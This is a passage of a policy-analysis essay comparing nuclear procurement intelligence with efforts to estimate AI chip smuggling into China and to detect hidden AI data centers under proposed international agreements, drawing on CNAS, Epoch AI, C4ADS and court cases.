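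The main evidence on the other side is the record of countries that have sought nuclear weapons. In 2001, David Albright concluded in a review of smuggling cases for exportcontrols.info that few of them had managed without foreign help. Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea all relied on foreign designs or parts for their centrifuges. A program that bought nothing abroad would be less likely to be discovered, and so to appear on this list. But inspectors dismantled Iraq's program after the 1991 war regardless of what its purchases had revealed, and found that it too had bought heavily from foreign companies.

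Kemp's successful countries may also be a poor guide to those governments worry about, because they include Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries and no need to hide from suppliers. He accepts that a state still has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because of their own institutions. He thinks export controls can make such weaknesses worse, and that they also help limit access to better centrifuges and to methods that don't use centrifuges.

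New manufacturing methods and AI could strengthen Kemp's argument. Allison and Herzog expect secret programs to become easier once software can stand in for scarce experts. They cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states will absorb such technology easily, because complexity and weak institutions have slowed bomb programs before. They reply that commercial AI is general-purpose, so many countries will already have people who can use it. In their model, detection starts well ahead of concealment and may lose its lead. The starting values are assumptions, so the model shows what the outcome depends on but doesn't forecast it.

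Kemp's argument is strong about what a patient state could do and weaker about what a hurried one will choose. Simple machines enrich slowly, so a plant that relied on them would need more of them, and its builders would order ordinary goods in unusual amounts. An analyst should therefore lower the expected chance of detecting a program, but not to zero. The size of the adjustment depends on the country. Finding no suspicious purchases is very weak evidence against a program in an industrial state with good workshops, but much stronger evidence in a country like Libya, which couldn't make its own rotors.

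Searches after the war found a record of Iraq refusing to buy uranium, which outsiders could not have considered beforehand. In May 2001 Iraq's embassy in Nairobi reported home that a Ugandan businessman had offered to sell it uranium, and that it had told him Iraq did not deal in such materials because of the sanctions. A state secretly rebuilding its nuclear program would have been less likely to refuse, though it might have suspected a trap.

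### When to act on a suspicion

Many people object to this kind of calculation because missing a bomb program is worse than raising a false alarm. A government that overlooks one may face a nuclear-armed enemy for decades, so perhaps analysts should lean toward alarm.

Missing a real program and acting against one that doesn't exist do different amounts of harm, but that difference should affect what a government does, not how probable analysts say the program is. Let *p* be the probability that a program exists, *C* the harm from acting against one that doesn't, and *M* the harm from missing one that does. If acting would prevent *M*, a government should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *M*).

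If missing a program is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a government should act once the probability of a program exceeds 10 percent. At the illustrative 20 percent, it should have acted before anyone had heard of the tubes. The harm from missing a program was a reason to act on a modest suspicion, but not to overstate that suspicion in reports.

Each possible action has its own probability threshold. If a round of inspections is a hundredth as bad as a missed bomb, it is worthwhile at a probability of about 1 percent. If a needless war would be half as bad as a missed bomb, the threshold for war is 33 percent. The two readings of the tubes, 25 percent and 88 percent, fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the evidence about rockets could have changed the decision. These figures are also illustrative, and the formula leaves out the chance that an attack fails or provokes the program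 it was meant to prevent.

When analysts adjust a probability to account for the stakes, policymakers can't tell. If the evidence supports 25 percent but a president hears 60, he will compare 60 with a threshold he has already lowered because a bomb would be so dangerous, and so he counts the danger twice. The Energy Department's analyst described something similar when he said his department had not wanted to declare before a war that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

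False alarms also do harm later. After Iraq, Bush wanted more certainty about Syria's reactor than he might have otherwise, and outsiders doubted reports that turned out to be broadly true. A government that considers only the immediate harm will set its threshold too low.

A government choosing between doing nothing and going to war can usually gather more information first, and that information is most valuable when one fact could move the estimate from 25 percent to 88 percent. In 2002, the CIA refused to take the easiest such step, which was to get the Medusa rocket's specifications.

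## What has tracing AI chip purchases found?

The purpose of a large order of advanced AI chips is rarely in doubt. The Nvidia H100, released in 2022, does the arithmetic for training and running AI models, and few buyers would want a thousand of them for anything else. It is less clear who will own the chips and where they will end up. American rules restrict their sale to China, which gives some buyers a reason to hide this information. Three research groups have tried to find out what reached China despite the restrictions, using court papers, trade records and online listings.

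### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Like the nuclear lists, these controls set thresholds, which for chips are based on processing performance. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before Washington required a license for it in April 2025. Washington lifted the H20 restriction in July, and China then restricted imports itself. In December the Trump administration agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy the stronger H200, subject to inspection and a 25 percent duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In January 2026,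 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

Until November 2026, an exporter could send even the best chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, unless the buyer's parent company was Chinese. Chinese companies could also rent computing power there. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains the rule that BIS issued on 16 November to narrow both gaps. Exporters now need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers. They also need one for any data center anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. TechCrunch put that amount at about 750 H100s,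 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### From online listings to an estimate

In the working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. They give a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

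The researchers started from reports by six news outlets, including one about a smuggler who handled a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers could have been advertising the same servers.

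To estimate unreported smuggling, Grunewald and Fist simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large quantities directly from server makers and send on a portion. For each uncertain input, such as the number of companies or the size of their orders, the simulation repeatedly draws a random value from a plausible range to produce a spread of possible totals.

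Those ranges are wide enough to change the total greatly. For 2024 they include roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five sellers moving 1,600 chips each, about the middle of both ranges, would bring in 120,000 chips. The same 75 sellers would bring in about 15,000 chips if they averaged 204 each, and 900,000 if they averaged 12,000. Reporters had found some sellers who handled dozens of chips a month and others with single orders in the thousands, so the news evidence couldn't narrow the range much.

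### Counting from both ends

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, published a larger estimate in April 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and counts in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s. Smugglers have to get every chip out of the legal supply chain and then deliver it to someone in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from the chips leaving the supply chain and once from the chips arriving in China.

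| | Chips leaving legal channels | Chips on sale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting evidence | Twelve alleged cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents | Reported numbers of sellers and sizes of orders |
| Main assumption | About 25 percent of smuggling comes to light | Sellers and volumes largely as in the CNAS model; about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers |
| Median total | 530,000 | 700,000 |
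| 90 percent range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The combined median is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

Nobody has measured the 25 percent in the first column. Epoch AI took it from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier deals. The reasoning is sensible, but tax authorities have far more staff and routine paperwork than BIS. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS's yearly enforcement budget is about $55 million, so the real rate could easily be lower.

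The model's median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. At a 25 percent detection rate, this implies that it counts roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 alleged, which is a fairly cautious discount. If only 10 percent of smuggling were detected, those 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million, and at 80 percent the total would be about 160,000. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and says the evidence can't settle the question.

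Two of the twelve cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. The calculation therefore assumes that undetected smugglers are similar enough to these two for a single multiplier to work. Investigators may notice large schemes more easily than small ones, which would make the multiplier too high. But a large scheme that looks like an ordinary cloud company may be the hardest to notice.

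The two columns agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Super Micro's servers appear in both the indictment behind the first column and the Financial Times reporting behind the second, and Epoch AI can't tell how many are the same machines. The second column also borrows its ranges from CNAS, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 to reach its estimate of 452,000. Because of these shared sources, similar totals from the three groups are weaker confirmation than they seem.

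### Counting only what the documents name

C4ADS (2026), the nonprofit that mapped Indian and Pakistani nuclear suppliers, used Chinese government records to find that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials sold the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

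Southeast Asian trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

C4ADS doesn't extrapolate from these cases to a total. It says only that they almost certainly understate the problem, which is a safe claim because it counted only chips named in documents. Its method mostly finds people who described their goods truthfully. The sellers behind the CNAS estimate described relabeling shipments as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia products in customs data would miss those. But C4ADS can identify the kind of institution that ended up with the chips, which is mostly not possible with the two larger estimates.

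### Where are Megaspeed's chips?

The third C4ADS investigation looked at who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, and found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. According to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), its registered parent is another Singapore company, founded in October 2023, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024.

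A fast-growing cloud company might look like this whether or not it was a front. Bloomberg's comparison of purchases with stock, which Epoch AI quotes, is stronger evidence. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had cataloged only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but some or all could be in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia hadn't cataloged. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between zero and 50,000 were diverted. If all 50,000 were found in Malaysia, the alleged total across Epoch AI's twelve cases would fall by about two-fifths.

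American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after their monitoring detected suspicious activity. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* list. American agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The official statement that described these events in November 2026 announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

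The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, during a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former head of Megaspeed. The scandal has revealed nothing new about the missing chips. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing doesn't prove a crime. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). One of the other six companies belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and denied ever diverting controlled chips.

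Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, though its prime minister said authorities had found no basis for prosecuting the former chief executive, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Malaysia may be better placed to find the chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reports that Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips since July 2025, that it never gave one to Megaspeed's local subsidiary, and that Malaysian customs is checking whether any chips left anyway. Chips that left before July 2025 would not have needed this permit.

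Even the amount Megaspeed bought is uncertain. In December, Business Times' *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit* (2026) reported a figure almost three times the import total, though deals can include hardware that never arrived.

### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors have got further in a case involving Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

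According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. The defendants directed a front company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from the manufacturer, so on paper the manufacturer was selling to a permitted customer. Company-1 could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying, and brokers sent most of the servers on to China. The indictment puts the value of servers that reached China in April and May 2025 at $510 million. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the full $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

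Prosecutors describe the false papers in more detail in a separate case. In late September 2026 they charged the owner of a Los Angeles-area computer company, who allegedly gave manufacturers documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterward an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims.

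The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public. An officer went to inspect servers that the company was supposedly storing. The indictment alleges that the real servers were already in China, and that in December 2025 Sun helped set up "dummy" servers for the visit and lied to the officer.

Unnamed sources had described a more elaborate version of this trick to The Information, a technology news site. They said smugglers set up whole data centers in Southeast Asia, waited for the inspection, then took them apart and carried the servers into China. Nvidia dismissed this as far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, and said it had no evidence of it, according to The Decoder. The dummy servers make the account more plausible but don't prove that smugglers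 moved whole data centers.

Nvidia argues more generally that smuggling isn't worthwhile. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that the company's spokesman said data centers are too complex to build easily from smuggled parts, and that Nvidia won't support or repair restricted products. This may well be true of the largest installations, but smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so buyers evidently expect them to work.

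### Beside the Khan network

Most of these methods resemble those of A.Q. Khan's suppliers. His network sent centrifuge parts to Dubai so that the manufacturer's paperwork showed a customer there, and chip smugglers have used Malaysia and Singapore in the same way. The Malaysian factory that made centrifuge casings for Libya believed they were for the oil business, and American manufacturers allegedly believed their servers were for users in Malaysia.

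Local law has also been a weakness in both cases. Malaysian police found that the factory had broken no local law. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' "unilateral export controls", but it does prosecute fraud, so a smuggler there may face more legal risk for lying to a supplier than for shipping chips to China.

The supply chains are very different, though. Khan's middlemen ordered from firms in 13 countries. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes the vast majority of the advanced ones, so somebody knows how many chips exist and who first bought them. CNAS also recommends software that would let an owner prove that a chip isn't in China, which isn't possible with an aluminum casing.

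Chip smugglers also sell to many customers in a fairly open market. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and researchers can count the advertisements. Khan, by contrast, sold to a few governments that had strong reasons to keep their purchases secret.

Estimating how many chips China has obtained is easier than finding a secret AI project. The customer for one $120 million order of H100s was an electrical appliance company. If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, the total would be the same whether the chips were spread over hundreds of businesses and universities or one hidden owner had a large share of them. An AI project would not have needed to smuggle chips either, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips legally in Malaysia.

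## Would orders for power and cooling equipment reveal a hidden AI data center?

Ten thousand H100s use as much electricity as a small town and turn nearly all of it into heat, so anyone running that many smuggled or unreported chips also needs heavy electrical and cooling equipment. Analysts who could recognize orders for this equipment might find a site even if they had lost track of its chips. But thousands of ordinary customers buy the same things, so a single order is usually weaker evidence than Iraq's order for tubes was.

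### What "hidden" would mean

No international agreement currently requires companies to disclose the AI data centers they build. "Hidden" therefore has a clear meaning only under proposed agreements to limit AI development, most of which rely on tracking chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and treat a site as hidden if it has enough computing power to break the agreement and nobody is monitoring it.

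The proposals differ greatly on how much computing power should trigger regulation. The strictest, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would make owners register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the number in two standard servers. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license above roughly 100 H100s and ban anything above about 10,000. Anthony Aguirre's limits are ten times higher, so his ban would begin at about 100,000.

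### The shopping list

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s need about 10 MW of power. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that 100,000 H100s need 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. The table gives rough equipment quantities for both sizes. The transformer and generator counts assume 2.5 MW units, a common size, and no spares.

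| Equipment | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, which step down the grid's voltage | 4 | 60, plus much larger ones at the grid connection | Utilities, factories, hospitals, office blocks |
| Switchgear, which connects and protects circuits | Several sets | Dozens of sets | The same |
| Diesel generators for backup, or gas turbines for a site off the grid | 4 | 60, or a few large turbines | Hospitals, oil fields, utilities |
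| Cooling plant | Large water-cooled chillers, usually with cooling towers | About 15 times as much | Chemical plants, chip factories, office towers |
| Fast network switches | About 300 | At least several hundred | Cloud companies, supercomputer centers |
| AI chips | 1,250 servers of eight | 12,500 servers of eight | AI and cloud companies, universities |

Chips are the largest cost. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover the server and the network. At those prices, the smaller site needs about $500 million of computing hardware and the larger one about $5 billion.

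A data center that draws no power from the grid has no electricity bill to reveal it, but its owner has to buy enough generating equipment to run it continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even these purchases may soon look normal, because some American policies encourage data centers to supply their own power.

### Who else is buying

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers larger than 10 MW. They thought this was probably an undercount because it missed many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. The industry has also built a great deal since then. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, computing other than AI used more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity.

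American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, several times what 10,000 H100s need, and the largest reach 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses also run heavy loads day and night.

Orders for cooling equipment would help somewhat to distinguish an AI data center from other buildings. Most cryptocurrency miners use fans, and Koopmanschap and Barten regard cooling as the main feature that separates data centers from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. An order for a row of cooling towers for a small building would therefore be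 unusual, but an analyst would need the delivery address to notice it. The owner could also avoid standing out by putting the chips in one corner of a large factory.

Even this clue is missing for smaller sites. Builders of a site with 1,000 H100s usually choose the same air-cooled chillers that supermarkets and hotels use. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units.

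### A transformer order and a chip order

The five tests for an order are how well it fits the buyer's ordinary business, how well it fits the suspected use, what else the buyer wants, how much the buyer wants, and whether the buyer is hiding something.

A food factory, a hospital group or a property developer might order four 2.5 MW transformers in the ordinary course of business. The order doesn't point any more strongly to an AI data center, because an AI site needs much the same transformers as a bottling plant.

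A buyer who orders large chillers and backup generators is more likely to be building a data center than a smelter. But ordinary data centers need the same equipment, so an analyst who finds these orders has probably found one of the many legal data centers.

Quantity is more revealing for the larger site, because an order for four transformers is unremarkable but few customers need 150 MW at one place. Manufacturers generally build the main transformers for such a connection to order, to suit the local grid, so they will often know where the transformers are going. The possible buyers are mostly utilities, heavy industry and the largest data centers and cryptocurrency mines, and analysts could plausibly check them all. This advantage will shrink as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate,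 a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need about a tenth as much electricity after five years.

Because anyone may buy a transformer openly, a false statement about its destination would be good evidence that something was wrong. A purchase through a shell company would be weaker evidence, since technology companies often build ordinary data centers through obscurely named subsidiaries to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors.

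Like Iraq's tubes, a transformer would serve the suspected purpose but also has a common innocent use. Somebody in any industrial country is certain to be ordering transformers whether or not there is a hidden site, so the existence of such orders has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly one. The tubes were an easier problem because analysts could have settled most of it by comparing them with one rocket, whereas explaining a year's transformer orders would require knowing about every new factory, hospital and mine.

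An order for 1,250 servers full of H100s is almost certainly for an AI data center. The sellers are also easy to find, since TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). But building an AI data center is legal, and the order doesn't show whether the site is hidden, because that depends on what the owner later declares.

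In a country where anyone could buy the chips freely, secrecy about a chip order would be strong evidence of a hidden site. It is much weaker evidence in China, because nearly every buyer of the best chips there has a reason to use a front company, as Iraq's rocket makers did. An appliance company that wants a chatbot may buy through the same Malaysian middleman as a secret military laboratory.

### Screening a thousand orders

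As an illustration, suppose inspectors screen 1,000 large orders for power and cooling equipment, five of which are for hidden sites. Their test catches 90 percent of the orders for hidden sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. This is a good test, with a likelihood ratio of 18.

| | For hidden sites | For other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 4.5 | about 50 | about 54 |

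Only about 8 percent of the flagged orders are for hidden sites. The test performs well on each order, but there are about 200 innocent orders for every order for a hidden site, so even a small error rate causes many false alarms. For half of the flagged orders to be for hidden sites, the inspectors would have to reduce false alarms to about one innocent order in 220.

An 8 percent chance is far too low to accuse a government of cheating, but it may be high enough to justify a visit. Inspectors who could go wherever they liked would find four or five hidden sites in 54 visits, far fewer than the 1,000 needed to check every customer. Rahman cites U.S. and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent. The two countries' last arms treaty, New START, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, so 54 visits would equal three years' allowance.

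Inspectors could look at satellite images first. If the images gave a second likelihood ratio of 18, independent of the first, an order that failed both tests would have about a 62 percent chance of being for a hidden site. The two tests may not be independent, though, because an owner who puts the chips inside a working factory has both a believable reason for ordering the transformers and a building that looks like a factory from above.

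The 90 percent catch rate is probably the most generous number in the example, because buyers for hidden sites will try to avoid detection. They can split an order among several companies or buy through an ordinary cloud operator. If this cut the catch rate to 30 percent, the test would still raise about 50 false alarms but would catch only one or two of the five sites, so only about 3 percent of the flagged orders would be for hidden sites.

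### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track AI chips first and look for secret data centers second. They argue that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips fairly easily. Such a cluster would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centers have more power than that. Inspecting data centers would also mean visiting many that have no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories. Scher and Thiergart still think that monitoring both chips and data centers would be best.

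Tracking chips also avoids much of the screening problem, because inspectors don't have to guess what a customer wants them for. They can compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number that owners declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that researchers can currently trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total, so it hasn't located most of the chips with known owners either.

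Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They expect satellites to find most sites above 10,000 if the owners don't try to hide them. Part of their evidence is a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better.

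Forecasters who wrote a scenario for a future agreement between the United States and China estimated how much AI computing power China could divert without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. They assume that China starts a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. Their 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's total, or 200,000 to 2.8 million of the roughly 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario projects for the start of 2029. They expect a project with about 500,000 to progress slowly because its legal rivals would have so much more, and they think someone would probably detect it. Their team disagreed about this part of the model, so the range is best read as an informed guess.

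None of this requires looking at transformer orders, and proposals for verifying AI agreements have paid them little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten's categories for the eight proposals' measures include illegal chip trade, financial intelligence and power use, but not orders for power or cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Procurement intelligence would fall under national intelligence, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues think could cover every part of the problem, though they call its effectiveness unclear.

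### Many small sites

Rahman is more enthusiastic, calling financial and procurement intelligence "very well-suited" to catching distributed training, in which many small sites connected by the internet train one model together. Such a network could avoid registration if each site stayed below the limit of 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulation, 625 sites with 50 older chips each could match the computing power Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. The hardware would cost about $441 million. Rahman compares dividing the training among small sites to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones, which money-laundering investigators know how to look for.

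But chip orders would expose this network, rather than orders for power and cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 16 H100s draws roughly as much electricity as a small shop and needs no special transformer or chiller. Distributed training therefore makes equipment orders nearly worthless as evidence. It makes chip orders somewhat better evidence, because training over slow connections wastes computing power and so needs more chips. Rahman estimates that training over household-grade internet costs about three times as much as training at one site. Running hundreds of sites also takes more people, any of whom might talk.

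Rahman says that purchases on this scale are easy to detect when private firms make them in market economies, but that no single conventional intelligence tool would be enough against a determined state. This is a large exception, because states are the adversaries that matter most for an international agreement. The simulation also goes well beyond experience, since the largest published run of this kind used roughly a hundredth of the computing power that Rahman considers feasible.

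Rahman, Scher and Thiergart all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict international limits on AI, so their agreement that governments should concentrate on chips is not quite independent. But Koopmanschap and Barten, who work elsewhere, agree that chip tracking remains workable at sizes where the search for hidden sites fails.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

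Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, reviews three types of arms control agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI would be no worse than ones governments have already managed. His argument concerns AI that depends on thousands of specialized chips, and it is strongest there because a chip is closer to a finished centrifuge than to an aluminum tube.

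The comparison with nuclear procurement is much weaker for power and cooling equipment. Export officials could watch for centrifuge materials partly because demand for them was modest. A country of Libya's size with no secret enrichment program might go years without ordering a ton of maraging steel, but every country buys transformers regularly, and data center companies now order them in very large quantities.

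No licensing system records who wants to buy power and cooling equipment. Ordinary transformers, chillers and diesel generators aren't on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. Governments could set thresholds for them, but the trade is so large that a threshold low enough to catch a 10 MW data center would also catch hospitals. A catch-all rule would help only after someone had identified a suspicious buyer.

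Import records are of little use when a country makes the equipment itself. Iraq had to import its copper conductor from Finland. But China has large industries that make transformers, generators and chillers, so a hidden Chinese site might not need to import any of them. Chip tracking has a similar gap, because China also makes AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, and a count that starts from TSMC's output would miss those made in Chinese factories.

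The owner of a hidden data center may not need to order any equipment. A government could move chips into a data center that it built years ago for something else, with the transformers and cooling already in place. Scher and Thiergart mention that a state with a nuclear navy might power a hidden site with naval reactors, without buying a turbine. The United States has at least 100 of these reactors, each producing tens of megawatts of electricity or more. If the owner did order equipment, it may have done so before the agreement existed, when nobody had a reason to track the orders.

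Hiding a data center somewhere unusual would require more revealing orders. Teague and colleagues studied data centers on the seabed, where the water provides the cooling. These would need steel pressure hulls, and the researchers count only about 14 to 17 countries that can build full-size submarines. They would also need power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Someone who watched those shipyards and cable ships would have a good chance of noticing the project. But Teague and colleagues expect a government to prefer a site disguised as an ordinary industrial building, because it can receive its equipment "in ordinary shipments".

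Equipment records could still help inspectors who already suspect a particular building. The manufacturer's files might show that a supposed warehouse had received 10 MW of transformers and a row of chillers, which the owner would find hard to explain. The foundry's drawing of Iraq's magnet iron helped inspectors in the same way in 1991.
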